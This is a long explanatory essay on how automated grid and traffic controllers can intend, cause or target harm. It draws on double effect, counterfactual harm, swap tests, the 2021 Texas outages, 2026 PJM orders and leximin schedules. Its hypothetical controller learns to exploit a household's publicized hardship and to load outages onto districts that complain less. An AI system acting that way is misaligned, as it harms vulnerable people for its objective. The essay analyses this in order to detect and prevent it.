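Suppose that if the controller did nothing in the shortage, the whole grid would collapse and 20,000 units of welfare would be lost. The controller instead cuts off the well-known household and scores −50. Now suppose the household were certain to suffer the same hardship even if the controller did nothing. The story would still reach the public, people would still turn off their heaters, and the shortage would end, so doing nothing would also score −50. Since doing nothing is as good as the cutoff once the hardship is certain, the controller intended the hardship.

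With the household off limits, the controller cuts the small feeder and scores −650. If the ventilator user's death were already certain and the controller did nothing, the grid would still collapse, so the death gave the controller no reason to act. Adding other outcomes to the set does not change this, because a death can never raise the score and the set would always work as well without it. The controller intended the feeder to stop drawing power. The death and the cold evening in the other homes are both side effects.

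The wider legal notion of indirect intent does not cover the death either. Ward and colleagues describe it as also including the "almost certain side-effects" of what an agent directly intends, but the ventilator user had an even chance of surviving. Mangan's fourth condition does not protect the user if the operator measures proportion by total welfare, since 650 is less than 1,000.

A ban on intended harm therefore misses the more likely danger, which is that a controller will cut off someone whose life depends on power even if that person's suffering does nothing to advance its objective. Any controller that sheds load can do this, but a controller can exploit publicity only if it has some way to learn how the public reacts.

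Even where the ban applies, its verdict can depend on how the engineer sets up the comparison. Suppose the engineer leaves out doing nothing and compares the controller's action only with cutting the large feeder. Guaranteeing the household's hardship while cutting the large feeder gives −1,050, far worse than −50. If the model has a single variable for whether the thousand homes are cold, fixing them as warm is enough to make cutting the large feeder attractive, so the controller appears to have intended only to keep those homes warm. Adding a variable for whether the large feeder carries power reverses the result. With that feeder fixed as live, the shortage ends only if the household suffers, so the hardship counts as intended again.

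Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that intention depends on the model. They use a version of the trolley problem in which the siding loops back to the main track, so the trolley stops only because it hits the man on the siding. The agent who pulls the lever intends the man's death if the model uses one variable for the hit and the death, but intends only the hit if the model uses two. A vendor could use the same trick by modeling the outage and the household's misery separately. If news of the outage alone were enough to make people save power, the misery would be a side effect, even though the controller had still made a spectacle of the household.

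Warren Quinn's version of double effect closes this gap. He objects to deliberately involving people in something that contributes to their harm because their involvement serves one's purpose, even if the harm itself does not. This covers the household whether the public responds to its misery or only to its dark windows. Unfortunately, it may also cover ordinary load shedding, since the controller deliberately makes the customers on a feeder stop using power, which leaves them cold. Quinn's principle is also weaker than a side constraint, because it only raises the benefit needed to justify such conduct.

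Whoever writes the ban should probably name the prohibited mechanism, such as using a customer's outage to influence other people, and should settle the variables and alternatives before anyone sees a result.

### An earlier attempt to automate the doctrine

In *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017) wrote the doctrine as conditions a theorem prover can check. The action must not be forbidden, its net benefit must exceed a set amount, the agent must intend at least one good effect and no bad one, and no bad effect may be a means to a good one. The program tests whether a harm is a means by deleting every statement that mentions the people or things involved in the harm. If the good effect no longer follows, the harm was a means.

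They simulated two trolley cases, each with two people on the main track. In one, the agent can switch the trolley onto a siding, where it will kill a third person. In the other, the agent can push the third person in front of the trolley. Each death counted as −1, and the net benefit had to exceed 0.5. Switching satisfied all the conditions, while pushing failed only the condition about means, because without the third person nothing stops the trolley. Simulating either action took about a second.

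Deleting a person is a cruder operation than fixing an outcome. The method handles the well-known household correctly, since without the household there is no story and no saving. It also treats the ventilator user's death as a side effect. But if the program treats the 400 homes on the small feeder as one group, the result depends on how the engineer coded the shortage. If the shortage is a fixed number, deleting the homes removes the relief and leaves the shortage, so their cold evening counts as a means and the program forbids ordinary load shedding. If the program adds up demand home by home, deleting the homes removes the shortage too, and the program allows the cut.

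The 2017 method also requires the system's intentions as an input. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord argue that a utility function alone cannot supply them, because most people would value a million dollars highly without intending to win it. Under Ward's definition, these people also don't intend to win the money, since nobody intends an outcome they believe they cannot influence. But his definition derives intention from the agent's choice, utility and causal model. It also works with probabilities, which the ventilator user's case requires and the 2017 method could not handle.

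### Tests on learned systems

Engineers often cannot directly determine what a trained controller is trying to achieve, so Ward and colleagues give a second definition that uses only behaviour. An observer guarantees an outcome and checks whether the system then acts differently. The two definitions agree if the system behaves optimally under every intervention and departs from an alternative only when it gains by doing so.

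They apply this to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which a program runs through a level to collect a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right. When researchers put it directly in front of the trained program, the program still ran to the end of the level. Its behavior didn't change when the coin was guaranteed, so getting the coin was not, on its own, the reason for its policy. A program trained with coins in many places stopped running to the end once the coin was in front of it, so it did intend to get the coin. Both programs would have looked the same on the original levels. A grid controller whose training never included a well-known household might likewise look harmless until it encounters one.

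The tests on GPT-4, a 2023 language model, are a handful of single conversations. A user who feared a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, and the model told the user to call for emergency help. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, the model recommended the aspirin, which suggests that it had intended its first answer to get the user to seek help. When instructed to make the user say "banana", it gave hints until the user said the word, and it kept hinting if the user said "apple" instead.

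The method can mislead. In one conversation, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that the model intended to teach the user to make explosives. More plausibly, the extra sentence indicated what the text was about, or made the model give more weight to avoiding harm. Ward and colleagues discuss both readings and do not choose between them. These demonstrations do not provide an error rate, and checking every smaller set of outcomes was not feasible even in CoinRun.

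A grid operator could run the same kind of test in a simulator. It would make the household's hardship public every evening, whatever the controller did, and check whether the controller stopped cutting the household off. As with C-4, a change in behaviour could have another cause, because observers cannot be sure what a system's internal model contains.

Other definitions would not count this controller's harm as intentional. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) considers a legal definition by R. A. Duff, under which someone intends a result if they want it, believe the act might bring it about, and act because of that belief. The paper suggests that a learning program could be said to want whatever its designers directly reward. The grid controller gets no reward for the hardship and loses 50 units because of it, so by this test it does not want the hardship.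 *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* counts an outcome as intentional if causing it is the reason for the algorithm's structure, and nobody built the controller to exploit a household. A prohibition that covered only what designers wanted would miss a harmful strategy that a controller had found by trial and error.

### What counts as harm

All these tests assume that the household and the ventilator user suffer harm. The most common definition of harm compares how well off a person is with how well off they would have been otherwise. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) turns this comparison into a quantity that software can use.

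In one hypothetical case, a disease kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway, so 80% survive. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. The survival rates are equal, so a program that scores only outcomes would rate the treatments equally. But half of the patients whom treatment 2 kills would have survived untreated. Its expected harm is therefore 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 deaths per patient, while treatment 1 harms nobody.

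To generalize, choose a default action $\bar a$, here giving no treatment. Let $U_a$ be a person's utility under action $a$, and $U_{\bar a}$ what the same person would have had under the default. The expected harm is

$$\mathbb{E}[h \mid a] = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\; U_{\bar a} - U_a)\big]$$

Expected benefit is the same expression with the two utilities swapped. The gain in expected utility over the default equals benefit minus harm, so an ordinary maximizer will accept any extra harm that comes with an equal extra benefit. Richens and colleagues replace the utility $U$ with $U - \lambda h$, where $h$ is harm and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the program avoids it.

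They tried this with a published model of how patients respond to the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, which other researchers had fitted to randomized trials. The dose with the greatest average effect was 19.3 mg a day. With $\lambda = 100$, the best dose fell to 17.3 mg. Compared with the 19.3 mg dose, a dose with 0.2% less benefit halved the expected harm, and one with 2% less cut it by 90%. The utility in this experiment was the reduction in symptoms, so "harm" means that a patient's symptoms end up worse than they would have been without the drug. It leaves out side effects such as weight gain, and no patients received the adjusted doses. Still, the experiment shows that forgoing the last small gain in a total can spare people a good deal of harm, at least when the response curve is flat near its peak.

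Richens and colleagues also prove that avoiding harm requires reasoning about what would otherwise have happened. For almost any objective that depends only on actions and outcomes, some change in the environment will make it favour an action that does more harm than an available alternative and brings the person no greater expected utility. This remains true even if the program retrains after the change. The proof does not establish how likely such a change is. The result is still a reason for a grid controller not to rely on a fixed penalty per death that ignores whether the person would have died anyway.

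The weak point is the choice of default. If the default is to do nothing, the ventilator user would have lost power in the collapse anyway, with the same 50% chance of dying, so cutting the small feeder doesn't count as harming them. The well-known household would have lost power too, and may also count as unharmed. If the default is to cut the large feeder, the user's risk of death alone contributes 0.5 × 500 = 250 units of harm. A fair rotation of outages would be a better default, because only what the controller did to someone beyond their turn would then count as harm.

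*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) compares outcomes with a default level of utility, meaning what a person is entitled to expect, instead of using a default action. On this definition, an action harms someone if it leaves them below that level and if taking it, rather than some alternative, caused that outcome rather than a better one.

Beckers and colleagues define causation to handle pre-emption, where one threat takes effect before another can. In their example, Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a cannonball hits him. He would have died anyway, so on a simple comparison with what would otherwise have happened, the heart attack did him no harm. Beckers and colleagues instead hold fixed the fact that the cannonball did not kill him. Without the heart attack he would then have lived, so the heart attack harmed him. By the same reasoning, a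 power cut that kills a ventilator user just before the grid would have collapsed harms that user.

In another of their cases, closer to infrastructure, a self-driving car finds a stationary car ahead and steers into the safety fence, injuring its driver, Bob, less than a collision would have. On their definition the car harmed Bob but did not *strictly* harm him, because the only alternative was worse. Bob replies that the car could have alerted him and that he would have steered around the obstacle. If the model includes that option, the car strictly harmed him. The two sides disagree about which options existed, and the definition does not settle that.

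The same reasoning applies to the 400 homes. If the only alternative was a longer blackout for everyone, cutting their feeder harmed them without strictly harming them. If the controller could have cut the large feeder instead, it strictly harmed the 400 homes, and it would have strictly harmed the thousand homes had it chosen them. A constraint against causing strict harm would forbid both cuts.

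Beckers and colleagues point out that comparing an action with a default can hide harm. If the default is to follow the clinical guidelines, and a doctor who follows them gives a patient a rare and terrible allergic reaction, the comparison finds no harm. Richens and colleagues answer that the definition Beckers and colleagues use sometimes attributes harm to harmless actions. They add that computing it is intractable except in simple models, so it could not have handled the continuous range of doses in their experiment. Beckers and colleagues concede that the computation is hard in general but expect the relevant models to be small.

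For a public utility, the entitlement approach seems the better way to decide whether an outage harmed someone, since a regulator can publish a minimum level of service. The counterfactual formula is easier to build into a controller that has to compare thousands of actions. Neither method specifies how to combine harms to different people, and *Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) shows that adding up everyone's expected harm can give inappropriate answers. Subtracting $\lambda h$ from a controller's score penalizes harm without forbidding it, so it is not a side constraint.

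### The swap test for targeting

A controller can also wrong people by choosing them for who they are, whether or not their suffering helps it meet its objective. A simple test is to swap two people's names, reputations, politics and complaint records between their homes, leave medical need, location and electrical load where they were, and see where the burden goes. If the burden follows the person to the other home, the controller was targeting them rather than responding to circumstances, which would have kept the burden at the same home.

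Formally, let $x$ describe all the homes, and let $\sigma_{ij}x$ be the same description with the identities at homes $i$ and $j$ exchanged. Let $b_k(x)$ be the burden that the controller places on home $k$. The controller passes if

$$b_k(\sigma_{ij}x) = b_k(x)$$

for every home $k$, every pair $i, j$ and every possible $x$. If the controller uses chance, the comparison is between probabilities.

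If the well-known household trades places with an unknown family next door that uses the same amount of power, the controller cuts off the house next door instead, because that is where the publicity now is. The outage follows the person rather than the house. If the ventilator user and a neighbour trade names but the ventilator stays in the same flat, the controller still cuts the small feeder. The controller was not targeting anyone in the second case, so neither a ban on targeting nor a ban on intended harm would have prevented the death.

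Targeting and intended harm can also come apart, as the last two cases below show.

| Case | Does the plan rely on the harm? | Does the burden follow the person? |
|---|---|---|
| Well-known household cut off for publicity | Yes | Yes |
| Ventilator user on the small feeder | No | No |
| Household picked by lot and publicized as a warning | Yes | No |
| Outages sent to customers who rarely complain | No | Yes |

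The swap test resembles anonymity, a standard condition in the theory of voting and social choice. A voting rule is anonymous if exchanging ballots between voters never changes the result. An aggregate objective that weights everyone equally is also anonymous, because the total doesn't depend on who receives each amount of welfare. The controller with this objective still failed the swap test. Its objective gives no weight to fame, but its policy makes use of the public's reaction, which depends on fame. A designer therefore has to test the policy as well as the objective to rule out targeting.

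Swapping pairs of people in a single evening's data is not enough, because a controller switches whole feeders and moving one quiet customer among 400 will rarely change its choice. The tester should also exchange the entire populations of two feeders. This extra test is needed only because nobody can try every possible $x$. The definition covers every $x$, and any rearrangement is a series of pairwise swaps, so testing every pair at every $x$ would already cover the exchange.

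### Using identity to protect people, and hiding it behind proxies

When the swap test is applied to a register of ventilator users, each entry should stay with the ventilator, because the register records a need. Suppose the register lists Ms A, and the tester exchanges her name with Mr B's. If the entry is updated to stay with her ventilator, the controller protects the same flat as before. If the register is left unchanged, the controller protects Mr B's flat, which has no ventilator, and the burden wrongly seems to depend on a name.

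A rule that forbade software to use personal data would thus remove the protection of the people most at risk. A better rule lets identity affect a decision only as evidence of a verified need. Permitting every use of identity that spares a person would be too broad, because somebody else bears the outage instead, and an operator could use the same permission to spare a minister's street.

A controller that had learned to exploit publicity could also use the register to find the people whose suffering would make the biggest story. One precaution is to give the register to the part of the software that enforces the risk cap but withhold it from the part that searches for the highest score.

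Deleting names does little to prevent targeting. A controller can pick out the well-known household by its meter number or its pattern of electricity use. A learning controller might also shift outages to district 7 because they produce few complaints there, even without any data on who lives in the district. Residents may complain less because they are poor or do not speak the language of the complaint line.

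The swap test as defined would miss this. If the residents of district 7 trade places with those of district 3, a controller that uses only district numbers still cuts district 7. The burden stays with the location, so the controller passes. But the residents' identity affected the policy during training. A tester can catch this by swapping the two populations in the training data, including their complaints, and retraining the controller. If the outages move to district 3, they depended on who lived in each district.

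Counterfactual fairness, which Kusner, Loftus, Russell and Silva proposed in 2017, uses a causal model to deal with proxies. By this definition, a decision about a person is fair if it would have been the same had a protected trait, such as ethnicity, been different and everything the trait influences changed accordingly. If ethnicity affects where people live and how often they complain, then district and complaint record change too, so discrimination through these proxies also counts as unfair.

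Counterfactual fairness goes too far if applied strictly to a grid. Where segregation has shaped a city, changing someone's ethnicity in the model would move them to another district, so cutting the only overloaded line would count as unfair to the people on it. Richens and colleagues mention, as related work, a path-specific version that lets the modeller accept some causal routes from trait to decision and reject others. The modeller could then accept an overloaded transformer as a reason to cut district 7 but reject a low rate of complaints. Somebody has to list the acceptable reasons, though, and a controller that learns from data will keep finding new ones that nobody considered.

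## Who loses power when a grid runs short?

Grid operators already have rules about whom they may cut off and in what order. The rules sort customers by what they use electricity for, how much they use and which power line serves them. They protect hospitals much better than they protect patients at home.

### From the first warning to the cut

Supply and demand on a grid have to match from second to second. When demand exceeds supply, generators slow down and the frequency of the current drops below its normal value, which is 60 hertz in North America. If it drops too far, power stations disconnect to avoid damage, which worsens the shortage and can cause the whole grid to collapse. Operators prevent this by shedding load, which means cutting power to some customers.

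American grid operators follow a mandatory standard from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC). The Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-26-23* (2026), an emergency order, quotes the main steps. The organization that balances supply and demand in a region warns the reliability coordinator, which has the highest authority over the grid there. The coordinator then declares one of three levels of Energy Emergency Alert, and may skip levels if necessary. Before requesting the third level, the balancing organization must start every generator that can run in time and call on customers who have agreed to use less. After that, it may cut off customers who have not agreed to use less.

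PJM Interconnection runs the grid for 13 states and Washington, DC. Its *Interim Resource Adequacy Service Proposal* (2026) lists PJM's emergency actions, which include paying customers to cut back, running generators at maximum output, switching off non-essential load in buildings, using back-up generators and lowering the voltage. The most drastic is a "manual load dump".

The grid operator usually tells each utility how many megawatts to shed, in proportion to its share of demand, and the utility decides where. Its staff work from a prepared list of feeders and switch them off remotely. They leave out feeders that serve hospitals, emergency call centres and waterworks. They also reserve some for automatic relays, which cut load within a fraction of a second if the frequency plunges. After a set time, often less than an hour, they reconnect the first group and cut another. Great Britain's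 emergency plan divides customers into 18 lettered blocks and cuts each for three hours at a time.

Because the switch controls a whole feeder, an exemption applies to every building on it. A house that shares a feeder with a hospital keeps its power, while a ventilator user two streets away may lose it.

### Texas, February 2021

In February 2021, extreme cold pushed up demand for heating in Texas and froze power stations, wind turbines and gas wells. Early on 15 February, the state's grid operator, ERCOT, ordered utilities to start cutting off customers' power, and the cuts eventually reached 20,000 megawatts. The grid's frequency stayed below 59.4 hertz for more than four minutes. If it had stayed there for nine, more power stations would have disconnected, and the grid might have collapsed.

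A joint investigation by NERC and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate electricity markets, found that more than 4.5 million people lost power, some for as long as four days. The Texas health department attributed 246 deaths to the storm, about two-thirds of them to the cold. Others died of carbon monoxide poisoning, in accidents, or when an existing illness got worse. BuzzFeed News compared total deaths with those in a normal February and estimated that the storm killed about 700 people. Neither figure isolates the deaths that load shedding caused, since the storm also broke power lines and made roads dangerous.

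Utilities in parts of the state could not rotate the outages. The cuts were so deep that once utilities had set aside feeders with critical customers or relays, they had few left to swap in. Austin's utility kept the same neighbourhoods dark for days while office towers on protected circuits downtown stayed lit.

In *Frozen Out in Texas* (2021), Carvallo, Hsu, Shah and Taneja compared satellite images of the state's lights at night and found that areas with a high share of minority residents were more than four times as likely to go dark as predominantly white areas. Satellite images can't distinguish deliberate cuts from ice damage, and the result doesn't show that anyone selected those areas because of who lived there. A utility that chose which feeders to cut purely by their wiring would pass the swap test but could still produce this pattern if the protected circuits ran mostly through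 white areas.

The list of critical customers was also incomplete. Many gas producers had never told their utilities that their facilities were critical, so the utilities cut their power, and less gas reached the power stations. Protecting these producers would have increased the total power supply, so even an operator with a purely aggregate objective had reason to keep a better list. NERC has since required operators to plan for critical gas facilities.

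### People who need electricity to stay alive at home

Texas utilities keep a register of "critical care" residential customers, people whom a doctor certifies as needing an electrical device to stay alive. Registration mainly gives them extra notice before the utility disconnects them for not paying. The application form states that registration does not guarantee an uninterrupted supply and tells applicants to arrange their own back-up.

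People on Great Britain's Priority Services Register get advance notice of planned cuts and extra help during unplanned ones. In a national shortage, the emergency plan protects certain sites, including major hospitals, but does not exempt registered homes from the rota of power cuts. California's Medical Baseline programme offers cheaper electricity, as well as extra warnings when a utility plans to switch off lines to prevent wildfires. It does not keep the power on either. Pacific Gas and Electric's warnings missed more than a thousand Medical Baseline customers before its shutoffs in autumn 2019.

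None of these registers caps the risk to each person. A warning helps people who can travel or whose battery will outlast the cut, but it does little for someone who cannot leave the flat and has a four-hour battery in an outage like the one in Texas. People also have to know that the register exists, get a doctor's signature and, in some places, renew it. The US health department's emPOWER programme uses insurance claims to count the Medicare patients in each area who use electrical medical equipment. A utility could compare those counts with its own register to find areas where people are missing.

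### Switching off one house at a time

Utilities have a practical excuse for leaving registered patients in the outage rota. If the only switch is at the substation, they can spare one patient only by sparing everyone on the feeder. Many smart meters remove that excuse because they contain a switch that lets the utility cut off a single household remotely. Utilities use it mostly to disconnect people who have moved out or not paid.

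In the fictional evening shortage, the ban on using harm as a means and the risk cap together forced the controller to cut a feeder with 1,000 homes. With remote switches, it could cut 399 of the 400 homes on the small feeder, leave the ventilator user connected and cut one home elsewhere instead. That would satisfy both rules and lose 400 units instead of 1,000, but only if the utility knows which home has the ventilator. The same switches would also let a controller single out the well-known household, or anyone else, which it can't do when the smallest unit it can cut is a feeder.

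Meters can also limit a household's supply without cutting it off. When an Italian household falls behind on its bills, the supplier can have the available power reduced to 15% of the contracted level before disconnecting the home. In 2023 the South African utility Eskom tried a similar limit during load shedding in Fourways, a suburb of Johannesburg, restricting homes with smart meters to 10 amps. At 230 volts that is 2.3 kilowatts, enough for lights, a refrigerator and most home medical devices, but not for heating a whole house.

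Remote switching is a poor substitute for relays because commands may take minutes to reach thousands of meters, and some will not arrive. Anyone who broke into the system could also cut off power to a city. A utility would probably keep its substation switches for the first few seconds of an emergency and use meters after that.

### Calling on data centres' generators first

American officials have recently tried to spare homes by getting very large customers off the grid first. In May 2026, during unseasonable heat, PJM expected to have less than 5,800 megawatts in reserve at the daily peak and asked the federal government for help. On 18 May the Department of Energy authorized PJM to make data centres and other large industrial and commercial sites run their back-up generators. The three-day order allowed this only as a last resort before cutting off customers, or once those cuts had begun.

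A second order covered 1 to 8 September and also directed PJM to run specified generating units, according to the Department of Energy's *Federal Power Act Section 202(c)* (2026). In *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres*, Combs (2026) reported that PJM had a similar authorization in October. *PJM, DOE Declare Energy Grid Emergency Amid Record-Breaking Warm Temperatures* (Trujillo, 2026) describes several emergency alerts that PJM issued on 14 October because of heat and high demand. Power companies normally take equipment out of service for repairs in the mild weather of spring and autumn. In *Providing Reliable Electricity in a New Reality*, Souder (2026), who directs PJM's system operations, explains that the window for this work has shrunk, partly because of demand from data centres.

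A controller that maximizes aggregate welfare would favour the same policy. If a home draws 2.5 kilowatts, one 50-megawatt data centre uses as much power as 20,000 homes, and it can leave the grid without shutting down if its generators work. The people most likely to suffer are its neighbours, who breathe the exhaust if the generators burn diesel. They would be statistical victims, and their illness would be a foreseen side effect. The May order required sites to follow environmental rules on monitoring and record-keeping "to the maximum extent feasible", and PJM had to report within a day which generators it had used.

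The department exempted generators that serve a critical need, including those at hospitals, emergency call centres, water plants, gas pipelines and defence sites. This stopped PJM from commandeering a hospital's back-up supply, but it did not give the hospital, or a patient at home, a right to grid power. The department listed types of facility and then added "other similar facilities", so it is unclear how the exemption would apply to a commercial data centre that runs a hospital's records system.

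### The plan to make new data centres bear the shortage

The emergency orders were temporary, but on 13 August 2026 PJM (2026) asked FERC to approve a lasting arrangement called Interim Resource Adequacy Service. It would apply to sites with a peak demand of 50 megawatts or more that began service after 1 June 2027, and to expansions that took an existing site over that size. Unless such a customer brought enough new generating capacity to cover its own demand, PJM could require it to cut back at the first alert level, even before calling on customers who are paid to do so. PJM would set how many megawatts each area had to cut, and the states and utilities would pick the sites.

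PJM argued that these customers were a separate class because their demand, without new supply to match it, would help cause the shortage. The plan therefore assigned the burden by responsibility rather than by need or total welfare. It also let customers escape the burden by adding supply, which a household whose feeder is shut off cannot do. The cutoff date is harder to defend, because a data centre that opened in May 2027 would add as much to the shortage as an identical one that opened in July, but only the later one would have to cut back first.

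FERC rejected most of the plan on 9 October. *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan* (Howland, 2026) reports that FERC objected because the plan intruded on the states' jurisdiction and might be discriminatory. *FERC Told PJM You Cannot Curtail Your Way Out of a Shortage* (Gayed, 2026), from an investment newsletter, quotes FERC's finding that parts of the plan would "dictate which retail customers taking retail service will be curtailed". PJM had left the choice of sites to states and utilities to avoid this problem, but its rule would still have determined which kind of customer was curtailed first. FERC did accept the 50-megawatt definition and a registry of large customers.

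FERC's jurisdictional objection concerns who may make the rule, so a state could still decide to cut data centres first in a shortage. By mid-November, grid operators had filed further proposals on large customers, as Howland (2026) describes in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*. PJM proposed to study new large customers and new generators together in a single one-year review, while other operators concentrated on flexible demand, rules for customers who bring their own capacity, and clearer costs.

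| Rule | What it depends on | Does it list private individuals? |
|---|---|---|
| Exemption from rolling blackouts | Critical sites on the feeder | No |
| Medical-equipment registers | A resident's certified need | Yes, mainly to warn or assist them |
| 2026 back-up generation orders | Type of site and its generators | No |
| PJM's rejected plan | Size, start date and new capacity | No |

None of these rules directs a burden at a named person. But the registry of large customers identifies particular sites, and an area may have few of them, so "any new customer over 50 megawatts" could in practice mean one company. Such a rule could pass the swap test even if its drafter chose the threshold with that company in mind.

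### Dividing scarce power with leximin

Some customers are exempt from outages, but utilities still have to share the outages among everyone else. One method is leximin, which makes the worst-off person as well off as possible, then the second worst-off, and so on. *Fairly Wired* (Hartman, Baghel and Segal-Halevi, 2025) applies it to places where demand regularly exceeds supply. The paper measures a household's welfare by $u_i$, the fraction of time that household $i$ has power. Two schedules are compared by sorting each one's values from lowest to highest and finding the first position where they differ. The schedule with the higher value there is better.

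In one example, three households each need 2 kilowatts and the supply is 4 kilowatts, so only two can have power at once. Household 2 gets its electricity through household 1, so it can be on only when household 1 is on. Household 3 has its own line. Households 2 and 3 can never be on together, because household 1 would have to be on as well and the three would need 6 kilowatts. The worst-off household can therefore have power at most half the time.

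One schedule alternates between households 1 and 2 together and household 3 alone, so that each has power half the time:

$$(u_1,u_2,u_3) = (\tfrac12,\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$$

This already does as much as possible for the worst-off. But household 1 could also stay on during household 3's turn without taking anything from anyone. Leximin requires this, and the result is

$$(u_1,u_2,u_3) = (1,\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$$

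Household 1 gets twice as much power as each of the others because of where it sits on the line. If each household had its own line, the three could take turns in pairs and each have power two-thirds of the time.

Fairness does not lower the total in this example. Leaving households 1 and 2 on permanently and household 3 off permanently gives $(1,1,0)$, which also totals 2, so the two schedules score equally under an aggregate objective.

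Now suppose household 3 needs 4 kilowatts. It can no longer share with household 1, so leximin gives each household half the time, for a total of 1.5. Maximizing total connection time would leave household 3 off and keep the total at 2, so leximin reduces the total by 25%. But both schedules supply 4 kilowatts at every moment, so if the utility counts energy delivered, fairness again causes no loss. Any reported loss from fairness depends on what is counted.

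Hartman and colleagues prove that the leximin schedule is hard to compute exactly, even when every household has its own line. Suppose the supply is half of total demand and the utility wants everyone to have power at least half the time. It must then use the full supply at every moment, which requires splitting the households into two groups with exactly equal demand. No known method finds such a split quickly for every list of demands. But for networks that branch like a tree, the paper gives an algorithm that gets as close to the leximin schedule as the user likes in a reasonable time.

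The model treats an hour without power as equally bad for everyone, so a ventilator user would be cut off in turn like anyone else, unless the model used expected welfare instead. In the evening shortage, if everyone starts out equally well off, the worst individual loss is 50 units when the controller cuts off the well-known household, 251 when it cuts the small feeder and 1 when it cuts the large one. Under leximin, the controller therefore cuts the large feeder, as it did under the ban and the risk cap together. Unlike the ban, leximin doesn't forbid using someone. If publicity about a household's very mild discomfort, a loss of 0.9 units, could end the shortage, a leximin controller would cause that discomfort. It would also cut power to a million homes to spare one person a loss slightly larger than any of theirs.

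### What fairness costs

Engineers use the term "price of fairness" for the efficiency lost by choosing a fair schedule. In *Fairness for distribution network operations and planning*, de Carvalho, Liu and colleagues (2026) review the measures of fairness that researchers apply to local grids, from equal shares to shares based on merit. The loss calculated under one measure may not hold for another.

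Evidence from neighbouring problems suggests that fairness can reduce a system's overall performance only slightly, or even improve it. *Human-Aware Power Restoration for Fair Outage Experience in Distribution Systems* (2026) reports a simulation of repairs after outages in which planners divided a network among crews by expected number of failures instead of by distance. Each crew's area then had between 87 and 95 failures, and service came back faster than under the distance-based plan, with about 2% of load still unserved after 30 days. The paper's figures need checking, because it gives a standard deviation of 6.9 for the failures, which is impossible for that range. The simulation also tested sharing work evenly among crews, which is different from sharing outages evenly among customers.

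Chen and Xu (2026), in *Fairness as an Investment*, study virtual power plants, in which a company pays households to let it draw on their batteries and other devices. A company interested only in today's profit keeps calling on the cheapest households. Chen and Xu limit the gap between the households that supply the most and the least. In their analysis, shifting supply from one household to another costs money now but can keep more people willing to take part later, while cutting total supply just to make it equal has no such benefit.

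For example, suppose the company would otherwise take 10 kilowatt-hours from Ann and none from Bob, who has only 3 available. Strict equality means taking 3 from each, so the total falls from 10 to 6. If the rule only requires halving the gap, the company can take 7.5 from Ann and 2.5 from Bob and still get 10. Using data from Norway, Chen and Xu found that a well-chosen degree of fairness could increase long-run profit.

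That gain depends on volunteers who may leave, whereas people in a rolling blackout did not volunteer. But the warning about strict equality does apply to load shedding, because cutting off everyone would satisfy a rule that only required equal outages. None of these studies measured how much fairness reduced total welfare in a real rolling blackout, so a utility that adopted leximin would have to estimate the loss on its own network.

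### What software does and what people decide

Machine-learning programs help grid operators forecast demand and the output of wind and solar farms. Conventional optimization software, which follows equations that engineers wrote, calculates how much each power station should produce. In 2025 California's grid operator announced a trial of generative AI to read reports on out-of-service equipment. Researchers have gone further in simulations, for example by testing a learning controller with a shield, which is a program that blocks forbidden actions.

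People still make the main decisions in a shortage. The NERC standard that the Department of Energy quotes provides for "operator-controlled manual Load shedding" alongside automatic schemes that respond to low voltage or frequency. Staff at the reliability coordinator declare the alert, grid operators decide how many megawatts to shed, and utilities decide in advance which feeders are exempt. The relays in the automatic schemes act without human approval, but they follow fixed settings and do not learn.

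This division of labour would be hard to keep if utilities began shedding load by household. At 2.5 kilowatts a home, shedding the 20,000 megawatts that Texas did would require selecting eight million homes. An operator with a few minutes to prevent a collapse can approve a total in megawatts, but cannot check eight million choices for an overlooked ventilator user or a household that someone wanted to punish.

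## Who bears delay and danger when software manages traffic?

Two traffic control systems, SCOOT and SCATS, adjust the lights at more than 60,000 junctions. A grid operator could not check eight million individual cutoffs, and nobody tries to check each of these adjustments. The vendors keep the details of how the systems work secret, but *FairSCOSCA* (Riehl, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs the main steps from published studies.

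### What traffic signals maximize

Both systems use detectors in the road to estimate what fraction of each green light traffic uses. If a light is green for 40 seconds and gaps between cars waste 10 of them, the figure is 0.75. The software gives more green time to the approach with the highest figure, up to a maximum. It lengthens the cycle when the busiest lane's figure rises above 0.925 and shortens it when the figure falls below 0.875. It also times neighbouring lights so that traffic in the most congested area gets consecutive green lights.

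This method limits unfairness somewhat, because an approach with plenty of green time wastes more of it and stops getting more. Max-Pressure, an algorithm from the research literature, lacks this feedback. It favours the approach whose queue is longest compared with the queue on the road ahead, and Riehl and colleagues report that it can neglect some approaches almost entirely. A learned controller's behaviour depends on its reward, which is often the number of vehicles it gets through or the total delay it avoids.

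### One car on a side street

Suppose a main road has a queue that discharges 30 vehicles a minute, and one car on a side street needs 15 seconds of green. Letting that car through would hold back 7.5 vehicles on the main road, so a controller that maximizes throughput keeps the main road green. Fifteen seconds later the comparison is the same, because the reward doesn't depend on how long the car has waited. The car stays there until the queue on the main road clears.

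Minimizing total delay does not help. If the rush lasts another $T$ minutes, serving the car now delays $30T$ vehicles by a quarter of a minute each, or $7.5T$ minutes in all. Leaving the car until the end delays it by only $T$ minutes. The calculation favors the main road by the same ratio whether the rush lasts ten minutes or two hours.

A rule could limit the wait for the first car in any queue to two minutes. The controller could comply by giving the side street 15 seconds in every two minutes. The main road would then pass 52.5 vehicles in that time instead of 60, a loss of 12.5%. The loss would be 25% with a one-minute limit and 5% with a five-minute limit. A penalty that grew with waiting time would also get the car through eventually, but the busier the main road, the longer the driver would wait.

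The junction must be able to meet the limit. Five approaches that each need 15 seconds cannot all have a turn within a minute. The rule covers only the first car because drivers further back will wait longer than two minutes if cars join the side street faster than its green light can clear them.

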